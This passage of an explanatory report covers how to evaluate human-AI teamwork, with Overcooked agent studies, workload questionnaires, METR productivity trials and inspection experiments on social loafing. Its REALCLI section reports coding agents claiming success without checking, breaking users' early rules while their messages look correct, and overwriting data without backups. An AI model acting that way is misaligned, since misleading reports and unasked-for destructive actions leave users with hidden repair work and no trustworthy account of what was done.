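Wang and colleagues found that their partners ranked five agents in Counter Circuit in the same order as people did, while an imitation-trained proxy's ranking matched people's less closely. This supports using the partners to predict which agents will score well with people. It doesn't show that the partners pass onions as often as people do, or respond as people do when an agent ignores them.

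### The user study

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students aged 18 to 31. Five took part in a pilot, leaving 31 for the final study, although the tables give averages over 36 runs. Nearly two thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Each participant practised with a scripted agent and then played 16 rounds, each with a different trained partner.

The rounds were short. The published paper describes the task as making three soups within a fixed time, while the preprint's appendix says one soup within 60 seconds. Neither description seems complete, because the best teams scored 120 points, which is six soups. A beginner who meets a new partner every round has little time to work out a shared plan, so the results are about first encounters and could change with practice.

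The next table gives the average results with people. The figures per soup are the number of constructive interdependencies divided by the number of soups, where each soup is worth 20 points.

| Agent | Kitchen | Reward | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.21 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.00 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 82% |
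| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.11 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.55 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.87 | 11.37 | 4.0 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.10 | 8.69 | 3.9 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.55 | 12.05 | 4.0 | 41% |
| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.34 | 7.06 | 4.0 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable sign of cooperation only when the task requires both partners.

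The correlation is probably strong because each soup requires a fixed number of handovers. In Forced Coordination, the player on the left has to make four handovers for every soup (three onions and a dish), and every agent averaged almost exactly four. More soups therefore mean more handovers, however well the partners get on. The correlation confirms that the software counts what it should, but it is little evidence that high-scoring teams cooperated more willingly.

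The weak correlation in Counter Circuit may mean that reward is a poor measure of cooperation, as Biswas and colleagues argue. But handovers may also have done little to raise these teams' scores, since each one takes two extra interactions and helps only if it saves enough walking. The teams also had so few constructive interdependencies that there was little variation to correlate with reward. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator could not have inferred close cooperation from the scores of teams with COLE, which averaged nearly four soups but only about one constructive interdependence for every two soups.

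Dividing by the number of soups also changes how the agents rank. Teams with COLE had the most constructive interdependencies per round in Counter Circuit, but teams with FCP had the most per soup, because they delivered so few soups. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) studies groups of agents with complementary jobs in a foraging task and uses a similar ratio, the share of all tasks that were completed through cooperation. That ratio is easy to compare across teams, but it would treat a soup with one handover the same as a soup with four.

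The study is a weak guide to which of the four agents is best. With people in Counter Circuit, the agents ranked COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP by reward. Wang and colleagues' own test with people in the same kitchen ranked them HSP, FCP, MEP and COLE, almost the reverse. Several other figures changed between the preprint and the published paper. For example, in COLE's best result with a person in Counter Circuit, the number of constructive interdependencies went from 8.0 to 3.79 while the reward stayed at 120. Changes of this size are too small to explain the contrast between the two kitchens.

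### Offers that the machine ignored

The agents rejected 70 to 98 per cent of people's offers in Counter Circuit. This is the study's most direct evidence that the machines were poor partners, because it distinguishes teams where the person tried to cooperate and the machine didn't respond from teams where neither tried.

Not every rejected offer was a missed chance, however. The software records an offer whenever a player puts down something the partner could use, whatever the reason. For example, a person carrying an onion when the soup is ready has to put the onion down to fetch a dish. An offer may also go unused because the partner is busy, the pot is full or the round ends. In Forced Coordination, where the team can't score without handovers, the agents still left 37 to 41 per cent of offers unused. That range is a fairer baseline than zero, and the rates in Counter Circuit are still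 far above it.

A rejection rate measures only how often one partner ignores the other's offers. FCP took up fewer than 2 per cent of people's offers in Counter Circuit, yet its teams averaged almost one constructive interdependence per round. In most of these, the person probably picked up something that FCP had put down. An evaluator should therefore calculate a rejection rate for each partner, so as not to miss cases where a person ignores a helpful machine.

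The same agent's rejection rate also varied. In the preprint's results for the best human-agent teams in Counter Circuit, COLE rejected only 12 per cent of the person's offers, compared with its average of 70 per cent. COLE could evidently use a partner's onions sometimes, perhaps when the person put them where COLE was already going.

The participants did not seem to notice how often the agents ignored them. After each round, they rated on a five-point scale whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. In Counter Circuit, the average was 3.33, slightly but significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3. They also tended to agree that their partner had tried to work with them (average 3.31). They rated the agents as more responsive in Forced Coordination, so the ratings reflected some of the difference between the kitchens. Biswas and colleagues argue that such ratings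 can't replace a record of what the partners did.

People's preference for one agent over another is even weaker evidence of cooperation. In the earlier study by Strouse and colleagues, 114 people played with FCP and several older kinds of agent, and they preferred FCP to all the others. FCP also moved around more, which suggests that it got stuck less often. An agent can be easier to work around than the others and still not use the onions that a person puts on the counter.

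### Who gives and who receives

An evaluator can also check whether one partner does most of the giving, for example by calculating each partner's *giver-to-receiver ratio*. This is the number of times the partner was the giver divided by the number of times it was the receiver.

In a two-player round, the second ratio adds nothing to the first. Suppose that the machine gives to its partner $g$ times and receives from it $h$ times. The partner must then have given $h$ times and received $g$ times, so the two ratios are

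$$\frac{g}{h} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{h}{g}$$

and each is the reciprocal of the other. If the machine's ratio in a round is 0.25, its partner's ratio in that round must be 4.

The partners' average ratios over several rounds need not be reciprocals of each other. But for any set of positive numbers, the mean multiplied by the mean of the reciprocals is at least 1. If the two averages multiply to less than 1, the calculation must have left some rounds out of one average or used substitute values for them.

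Rounds in which one partner never gives could cause this. Suppose the machine gives once and receives four times in one round, then gives nothing and receives three times in the next. Its ratios are 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. The person's ratio is 4 in the first round and undefined in the second, because it requires dividing three by zero. If the evaluator drops the second round for the person, the person's average is 4, and the product of the two averages is 0.5. Reporting the total given in each direction is safer. In this example, the machine gives once and the person gives seven times.

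Even accurate totals would not show who worked harder. A cook who receives onions may then fill the pot, fetch the dish, plate the soup and serve it. A partner with a low ratio received more often than it gave, but its workload could be heavy or light.

### Why low interdependence does not prove free-riding

Team A's two cooks split the work evenly but hand nothing to each other, so the team has no constructive interdependencies. The cooks may be wasting time by not working together, but neither is free-riding.

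Consider Team D, in the same kitchen. Six times, the machine takes a dish and puts it on the counter, and it does nothing else. The person does the rest, and the team delivers six soups for the usual 120 points. Each dish ends up in a delivered soup, so the team has six constructive interdependencies, more than three times the highest average in the user study for this kitchen. The machine is the giver every time, and the person never rejects an offer. But fetching the dishes accounts for only 6 of the team's 36 counted steps, so the person does 83 per cent of the work.

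| Team | Shared points | Constructive interdependencies | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 120 | 6 | 83% |

The interdependence measure shows whether the partners used each other's work, and the contribution share shows how much of the work each one did, so neither can replace the other. An evaluator who treated low interdependence as a sign of free-riding would suspect Team A and clear Team D.

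Working alone can even be the right response to a partner. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of tests for agents that learn to work in groups, includes a version of Counter Circuit in which the other cook never moves or helps. To succeed, the agent has to detect this and make the soups by itself. A perfect performance would have no constructive interdependencies, so both cooks would have a count of zero even though one did all the work.

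The user study gives good evidence that the four agents seldom built on what people did in Counter Circuit, but it doesn't show who did the work. The results don't include how many onions each partner put in the pot, how many soups each served or what either could have made alone. COLE's teams averaged nearly four soups per round, and either the person or the machine could have made almost all of them. COLE did most of the useful work when paired with the scripted partner, but a person, unlike the script, can respond to an unhelpful machine by cooking alone.

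A high rejection rate suggests wasted effort. A person needs two interactions to fetch an onion and leave it on the counter. If nobody uses the onion, those interactions are wasted, and a count of key events excludes them. This can happen even when the machine does more than half of the productive work.

An evaluator looking for free-riding should first check the contribution share and the solo baseline. If the machine did little and could have done much more, the rejection rate helps explain why. A machine that ignored many usable offers failed to take up available work. If there were few offers, the person may have preferred to work alone or may have given up on the machine in earlier rounds.

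### Dependence in shared documents

The same approach can work outside games if the log shows which piece of earlier work each action builds on. Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026), in *Teams Without Teams*, measured dependence among Wikipedia editors, using more than 10 million human edits to 52,437 medical articles. For each action $e$, they identify the earlier contribution $par(e)$ that it acts on, where the record allows it. If $u(e)$ is the person who performed the action, it depends on someone else's work when

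$$u(e) \neq u(par(e))$$

The same rule could apply to a report that a person writes with an AI system. If the AI system drafts a paragraph and the person revises it, the revision depends on the AI system's work. If each writes separate paragraphs and never works on the other's, neither one's work depends on the other's, as in Team A.

Baillie-Dawe and colleagues measure coordination separately from dependence, as the share of actions that follow soon after someone else's. A person and a machine editing different paragraphs at the same time would score high on this measure, even if neither ever used the other's text.

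The basic rule for dependence has nothing like the goal-reaching and non-looping tests. If the machine adds a false claim and the person deletes it, the rule counts the deletion as dependent on the machine's work, just as it would count a useful revision. An evaluator could check whether the text survives into the final version, much as an onion has to end up in a delivered soup. But that check would also exclude the person's deletion, which may have been the most valuable work in the session.

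## Measuring what the result costs the human

An edit log records the deletion of a false claim as one action, whether the person spotted the error at once or spent an hour checking the claim. To find out how much the work demanded of the person, an evaluator has to measure the *interaction cost*, which is the time, turns, corrections and mental effort the person spends to reach the result.

Suppose a person plans two similar holidays, each with a different chatbot, and the plans turn out equally good. The first chatbot asks about dates and budget and then writes the plan. The second guesses, and the person has to correct it nine times. If only the plans are scored, both chatbots get the same score, even though the person had to do far more work with the second.

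The evaluator should report the person's effort alongside the quality of the result, because low effort could mean that the person accepted the first draft without reading it.

### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The best-known questionnaire for mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates it on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. The last two columns show hypothetical answers for one person.

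| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace felt | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How well they did, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 20 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated or stressed they felt | 40 | 1 |

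The weights come from a second step. The person sees the scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that added more to the workload. A scale's weight $w_k$ is the number of times the person picked it, and the overall score combines the weights with the ratings $r_k$:

$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, r_k$$

Here the score is 770 divided by 15, or about 51. Many researchers skip the second step and report the plain average of the six ratings, which is 40 in this example. Two studies can therefore use the same questionnaire and get scores that aren't comparable.

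The performance scale mixes the result into the workload score, because a person who is pleased with the result reports a lower workload. Reporting the six scales separately avoids this. People also use the rating scales differently, so it is safer to compare one person's ratings of two machines than two people's ratings of one machine. A low score may mean either that the machine took over demanding work or that the person stopped paying attention.

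### Spare attention and time

A secondary task measures mental load without asking the person to judge it. For example, a person working with a machine might also press a button whenever a tone sounds. If they take 0.4 seconds on average with one machine and 0.7 with another, the second machine probably leaves them less spare attention. But the tones may disturb the main work, and people who decide to ignore them will respond slowly with any machine. The evaluator should check that the main work didn't suffer and that the person kept responding.

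Timing measures need clear start and end points. *Elapsed time* runs from the start of the task to the end. *Active time* includes only the periods when the person is working on the task. *Repair time* runs from when the person notices an error until they fix it. If a machine works alone for 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the elapsed time is an hour but the active time is only 10 minutes.

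Clock time and self-reported effort can rank two jobs differently because the longer job may be easier. Waiting 20 minutes for a machine to draft a report and then reading it for 10 may feel like less work than spending 25 minutes writing it by hand. People can also be wrong about how long a job took.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a large error of this kind in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

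Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Part of the work had moved from writing to checking, which may have felt easier and therefore quicker.

These results apply to the tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's attempt to update them with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase.

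Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Measuring the time spent on each task had also become harder, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was running.

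A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured active human time instead. Participants all worked on making the same model fine-tuning script run faster, and each was randomly assigned one of two Claude models. After about 4.4 hours of active work, people using Fable 5 had matched what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Fixing the task prevents developers from choosing tasks that suit AI, but the pilot compares the two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

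Saving time is also different from producing more value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about value because AI can change which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand. If they would never have built it without AI, they did not really save that time.

### Productivity as quality relative to cost

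An evaluator can also estimate interaction cost from the conversation itself. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, define the productivity of a session $i$ as the quality of its result relative to its interaction cost:

$$P_i = z(Q_i) - z(C_i)$$

$Q_i$ is the quality of the result and $C_i$ is the cost. The function $z$ converts each to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task, so that the two are on the same scale. The cost is

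$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

where tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing, and the agent's tokens for the effort of reading. The agent's count half because people usually read faster than they write. Corrections have no term of their own, but they raise the cost by making the conversation longer.

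Suppose that travel plans have an average quality of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average cost of 3,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. Three sessions might then compare as follows:

| Session | User tokens | Agent tokens | Cost | Quality | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 3 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |

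Sessions 1 and 2 produced equally good plans, but the second took five times as much human effort. Session 3 gets the same productivity score as session 2 because the formula lets low effort make up for a worse plan. A traveller might well prefer the better plan, so an evaluator should also report quality and effort separately. Imai and colleagues found that their main results held under other weightings.

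They applied the formula to four tasks. Three came from Collaborative Gym, a research platform where a person and an AI agent share a workspace. The pairs planned trips, analysed tables of data or wrote the related-work section of a research paper. For the fourth task, 42 university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart. A language model scored each result from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.68 for the first three tasks and 0.74 for the charts.

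Among the travel plans with the highest quality rating, the work required of the human ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a ratio of about 70. This ratio compares the two most extreme sessions, and some trips may have been harder to plan than others. But in the other tasks too, sessions with equal ratings often differed by a factor of ten or more. The ratings alone would not have shown these large differences in human workload.

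The relationship between conversation length and quality varies by task. Longer conversations went with higher quality in writing about related work (a correlation of 0.55) and, more weakly, in travel planning (0.27). Length and quality had little relationship in table analysis (−0.13), and in the chart task the better results tended to come from shorter conversations (−0.48). A fixed penalty for length would therefore be unfair to systems used for writing.

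Users' ratings were a poor guide to how much effort they had put in. Among sessions of similar quality, users of Collaborative Gym were somewhat less satisfied when they had put in more effort (−0.24), but in the chart task, students who had put in more effort were more confident in their results (0.41). The other four ratings showed no reliable relationship with effort.

Imai and colleagues also found that users had to repair misunderstandings 0.83 times per session in the least productive quarter of sessions, compared with 0.22 times in the most productive quarter. Agents asked an average of 1.81 probing questions in both groups, but in the most productive sessions they fitted them into about half as many turns. The researchers conclude that when an agent asks questions early, the user has fewer misunderstandings to repair later.

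Part of this pattern follows from the formula, which penalises long conversations, so the least productive sessions will contain more of almost everything. Rates per turn are a fairer comparison, and users still made repairs about twice as often in the least productive sessions (0.080 per turn against 0.039), but they asked for or gave clarification at similar rates (0.067 and 0.054). The evidence is therefore stronger for repairs than for clarification, though it is still a correlation. Harder requests could have caused both the repairs and the low productivity.

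Token counts also leave out most of the work of checking. The count is the same whether a user skims a long itinerary or looks up every flight in it.

### Successful runs that still leave work to do

Some of the burden on the person appears only after the conversation, when they find that the result breaks a rule they set. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such problems in 101 tasks for agents that work through typed commands, such as cleaning data or building software. In one version of each task, the agent gets complete instructions at the start. In the other, a scripted user, played by an AI agent, reveals the requirements gradually, changes some of them and creates awkward situations.

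The researchers tested 11 language models in three agent programs and analysed the Claude Code runs in detail. In those runs, agents completed 46.8 per cent of tasks with the scripted user and 47.4 per cent with complete instructions. But the agent missed at least one collaboration requirement in 91.0 per cent of the successful runs with the scripted user.

Each task's script contains six situations that test how the agent behaves. For example, the user may casually ask for something that can't be undone, and the agent should confirm before acting. Each situation has a checklist, and failing any item counts as a miss. Another language model marks the checklist using the conversation and the state of the files. It passes an item only if there is positive evidence, and it goes by the files if they contradict the agent's claims. Situations that never arise don't count.

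This standard is strict, so the figure doesn't mean that the agents failed most of the requirements. If an agent handled each of six situations correctly two thirds of the time, and each result was independent of the others, it would miss at least one in about 91 per cent of runs.

Several kinds of miss would leave the user with extra work:

| What the agent does | What the user may have to do |
|---|---|
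| Forgets a rule from early in the conversation | Find the breach and get it fixed |
| Passes on raw error messages without finding the cause | Diagnose the problem |
| Reports success without checking the result | Test the result again |
| Leaves debugging code or unwanted files behind | Clean up |
| Overwrites existing data without a backup | Recover or recreate the data |

The first of these was common. Agents followed successive changes of instruction in 98.8 per cent of cases, but kept to an early rule in only 54.4 per cent. When they broke an early rule, the fault was in the finished files 91.3 per cent of the time. In about half of those cases where the checklist also covered what the agent said, everything it said was correct, so a user who read only the conversation would have missed the problem.

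Other misses make little extra work for the user. An agent that rereads a file mainly wastes computing. Meeting a requirement can also add work, since the user has to reply each time the agent asks for confirmation. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure anyone's time or effort, because the user was a script. The 91.0 per cent is the share of successful runs that contained a fault, and some of those faults would have given a real user more to do.

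### Which robot replies raised the person's effort

A robot that skips a clarifying question to save a person effort can create more work for them. Suppose someone working at a desk in the evening tells a robot, "It's dark in here," and it opens the curtains instead of switching on the lamp. The person has to notice the mistake, undo it and explain the request again. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show this problem.

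Thirty-two people each gave spoken instructions to a mobile robot with an arm. For one group of eight, the robot understood requests correctly and acted at once. For the second, it understood correctly but asked for confirmation first. For the other two groups, it misinterpreted requests in plausible ways, acting at once with one group and asking first with the other. Everyone did two tasks, stocking a grocery shelf and preparing a simulated injection for a critically ill patient, and rated their own communication effort after each on a five-point scale.

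Misunderstandings and requests for confirmation both raised people's effort, but their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The next table combines the statistical model's estimates for the grocery task. Each number is a difference in log-odds from the robot that understood correctly and acted at once. A higher number means that people were more likely to report high effort.

| | Robot acts at once | Robot asks first |
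|---|---|---|
| Understands correctly | 0 | 1.20 |
| Misunderstands | 3.91 | 1.48 |

By these estimates, the most tiring robot was the one that misunderstood and acted without asking. Asking first added effort when the robot was right and saved effort when it was wrong, but this difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). Four of the model's seven standard errors are exactly 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people on a five-point scale, so the p-values that depend on them, including the one for asking first, are hard to trust.

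The interviews support this pattern. People whose robot misunderstood and acted at once had to work out from its movements whether it had understood them. One began asking the robot which box held 30 grams of powder before asking it to fetch the box, in effect adding the confirmation step the robot lacked. A person whose robot always understood but kept confirming "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, though, people often welcomed the questions because a mistake would have been serious. Extra communication may therefore be worth the effort, and measuring effort alone can't show this.

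### When the agent takes over the coordination

In *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks questions too, but it also manages the task. It breaks the work into steps, tracks progress and asks the person only for what it lacks, such as a preference, a creative idea or permission. In the comparison condition, the person managed the work and called on the AI as needed. Both conditions used GPT-4o.

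Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 wrote story outlines. Each person used both versions, one led by the agent and one by the person, for 15 minutes. The travel plans met 87 per cent of the requirements when the agent led and 73 per cent when the person did. Outside readers also preferred the agent-led stories more often. Participants rated their mental effort on the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a single scale from 0 to 150. In story writing, average effort was 70.6 when the agent led and 87.9 when the person did. Effort was also lower with the agent leading in travel planning, but not significantly (p = 0.080).

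Tang and colleagues expected the biggest benefit in settings where AI is stronger than people, and their summary says workload fell in those settings. But their example of such a setting was travel planning, and the clear reduction came in the creative task. They also report only significant results, which makes it hard to judge how consistent the benefits were.

The study suggests that an agent can reduce effort by taking over the management of a task, even though it asks the person for more information. In interviews, people described the ordinary version as a "management burden" because they had to keep writing prompts and checking the output. But because the time was fixed at 15 minutes, the study can't show whether the new version saves time. The effort scores also leave out the work participants did the day before, when they filled in a questionnaire about the abilities, knowledge and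 authority that the agent could call on. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent, so part of the lower effort may reflect less control over the result.

### Work that moves to a third person

The measures so far cover only the person working with the machine. If that person sends the machine's output to a colleague without checking it, they spend less time and effort, but the colleague has to check it instead. An evaluation of only the original pair would count this as a saving.

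In a *Harvard Business Review* article, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. At their reported salaries, this time cost about $186 per person per month.

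The survey is good evidence that many people feel they are repairing AI output for others, but weak evidence of how many hours they spend on it. Recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and they estimated their time from memory. METR's trial shows that such estimates can be badly wrong. Colleagues also sent each other careless work before AI, and the survey doesn't show how much of that was replaced by careless AI-generated work. BetterUp, one of the organisations behind the research, sells workplace coaching and so has an interest in the problem.

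Software companies keep better records, because a colleague usually reviews code changes before they become part of the program. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Output rose, mainly among less experienced contributors, but the new code needed more rework. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less original code.

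Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar burden in companies. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. Coding became more productive, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a similar gap, in which developers wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

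An invented example shows how review can use up the time that the author saves:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Author's time per change | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Reviewer's time per change | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total time per change | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Changes the author writes in an eight-hour day | 2 | 4 |
| Review work this creates per day | 2 hours | 8 hours |

An evaluator who timed only the author would report that AI halved the time per change, but the author's and reviewer's combined time per change fell by only a fifth. The author also writes twice as many changes, and reviewing them now takes the reviewer's whole day. If the reviewer has only two hours to spare, three of the four changes will wait.

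Not all of the extra review is work that authors have passed on to reviewers. More code needs more review even if its quality is unchanged, and reviewers may look harder at changes they suspect an AI wrote. Chen and Stratton's comparison also assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends. But the larger share of changes needing revision is hard to explain by volume alone, and it fits with authors submitting less finished work.

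To catch this kind of shifting, an evaluator has to follow each piece of work until someone accepts or uses it, and record the time of everyone who handles it. For code, that means counting the reviewer's hours and the rounds of revision as well as the author's time. METR's trials timed only the developer who did the task.

Assigning AI at random to single tasks can also hide the burden. A reviewer who is busy with AI-written changes has less time for other changes, so the tasks done without AI slow down too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by assigning AI to whole teams that don't share reviewers.

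## Testing whether the human has stopped contributing

A short review may mean that the machine left little to fix or that the person has stopped checking. An evaluator can tell which with a *planted-error test*, leaving known errors in the machine's part of the work and counting how many the person catches. For comparison, other people should do the same task alone, since anyone may miss an error that is hard to see.

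*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation that distinguishes errors of *omission*, where people miss a problem that the machine did not flag, from errors of *commission*, where they follow its incorrect advice.

### Students checking circuit boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested 42 students for omissions. Each student searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images contained 96 defects, 24 in each of four blocks of 80 images. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the image they inspected and for how long.

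Some students worked alone. The others worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm that they had watched moving a camera over a tray of boards. They saw red marks where the robot had supposedly found defects, and they had to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot inspected nothing. The researchers had scripted the marks to cover every defect in the first three blocks and 19 of the 24 in the last, which left five for the students to find.

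Students working alone found 4.23 of these five defects on average, while students working after the robot found 3.30. This difference did not show up in the other measures. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. Afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

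The team's total would have hidden the loss as well. The next table assumes that students kept all of the robot's correct marks.

| Who inspected the boards | Defects found, out of 96 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 77 | 80% |
| Robot alone | 91 | 95% |
| Robot, then student | 94.3 | 98% |
| Robot, then a student as accurate as those working alone | 95.2 | 99% |

The team found 17 more defects than a student alone, and the students' lower accuracy reduced the team's count by less than one defect in 96. But the students' job was to catch the defects the robot missed, and the share of these that they also missed rose from 15 to 34 per cent.

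This is only moderate evidence of a loss. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The one-sided test is reasonable because the researchers predicted the direction in advance. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 defects for the loss.

The number of defects caught also varied more among students in the robot group than among those working alone (standard deviations of 1.59 and 0.92). If each student in the robot group had the same 66 per cent chance of spotting each defect, the standard deviation would have been about 1.06. Some students probably kept catching nearly everything while others caught very little, so an evaluator should report each person's catches as well as the average.

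A difference in the number of unmarked defects also weakens the comparison between the groups. Students working alone had 24 to find in every block, while students in the robot group had none in the first three blocks and five in the last. People tend to miss rare targets even when they work alone, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. This effect could explain some or all of the loss without any change in motivation.

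### Why other experiments found no loss

An earlier experiment, *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), asked people to fill gift bags with set numbers and colours of cotton balls. Each participant worked with a robot or another person, and the two either filled separate boxes or shared one. Sharing a box did not reduce the number of bags participants filled or increase their errors, but they reported the least effort when they shared with the robot. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, performance fell but reported effort did not. An effort questionnaire alone would therefore have been misleading in both experiments.

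In the gift-bag task, each partner's bags added to the total, so the robot's work did not make the person's unnecessary. Participants also thought the robot performed worse than the human partner. In the circuit-board task, by contrast, the students repeated work the robot had already done, and the robot had made no mistakes for about an hour.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested inspection by two people in turn. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which they had to tell apart from the letter F. In the first experiment, partners didn't see each other's marks, and neither the first nor the second inspectors did less than people working alone.

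In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed came from their partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then disappeared, leaving nine targets to find in the last block. The second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.21, a difference that was not significant. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, people working alone spent 7.6, and the first inspectors spent 8.9. Part of the gap between the first and second inspectors therefore came from extra effort by the first inspectors, who knew that a colleague would see their marks.

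The second inspectors may have noticed the test in the last block. The area that the other groups inspected shrank over time, but the second inspectors' area held steady or rose slightly at the end, which Cymek attributes to the missing marks. The robot's failures in the circuit-board experiment were less obvious because it still marked 19 defects in the last block.

Cymek also describes a 2022 study with Dietrich Manzey in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the ratings of a highly reliable first checker cut their own checks substantially and caught fewer defects, while those who could not see their partner's ratings did not cut back.

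| Task | Partner | Did the person see the partner's results? | Loss compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift bags | Robot that seemed weaker than a human partner | Shared box only | None in output |
| Circuit boards | Robot with no misses for three blocks | Yes | 3.3 of 5 defects found, against 4.2 |
| Chemicals | Highly reliable person | Yes | Fewer checks and fewer defects found |
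| Chemicals | Person | No | None found |
| Mammograms | Unknown person | No | None found |
| Mammograms | Person with no misses for three blocks | Yes | No significant loss |

The losses appeared when people repeated the work of a reliable partner and could see its results. Other studies that Cymek reviews support the idea that reliability matters. People who checked a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reviewer did not. In a test of ultrasound images, telling people that their colleague was highly experienced made no difference when the colleague had found only 66 per cent of the flaws.

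Reliability and visible results were not enough to produce a clear loss in the mammogram experiment. The chemical checkers had other tasks competing for their attention, which may explain why they cut back more. The theory of social loafing also predicts that people loaf less when others can see each person's work, which fits the first inspectors' extra effort.

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

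The best-known field experiment on this question is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to choose which of 44 job applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each applicant's actual ability. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

One group of recruiters never had AI. The other three knew that their AI was right about 75, about 85 or more than 99 per cent of the time. The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their AI, if they had one, and learned after each decision whether it was correct. The main results come from the last 32 applications, where they got no feedback. The two weaker AIs made errors of their own, so none had to be planted. At 75 and 85 per cent accuracy, they would be wrong on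 about eight and five of those 32 applications.

The next table adds the study's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| AI's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 | – |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 | 53% |
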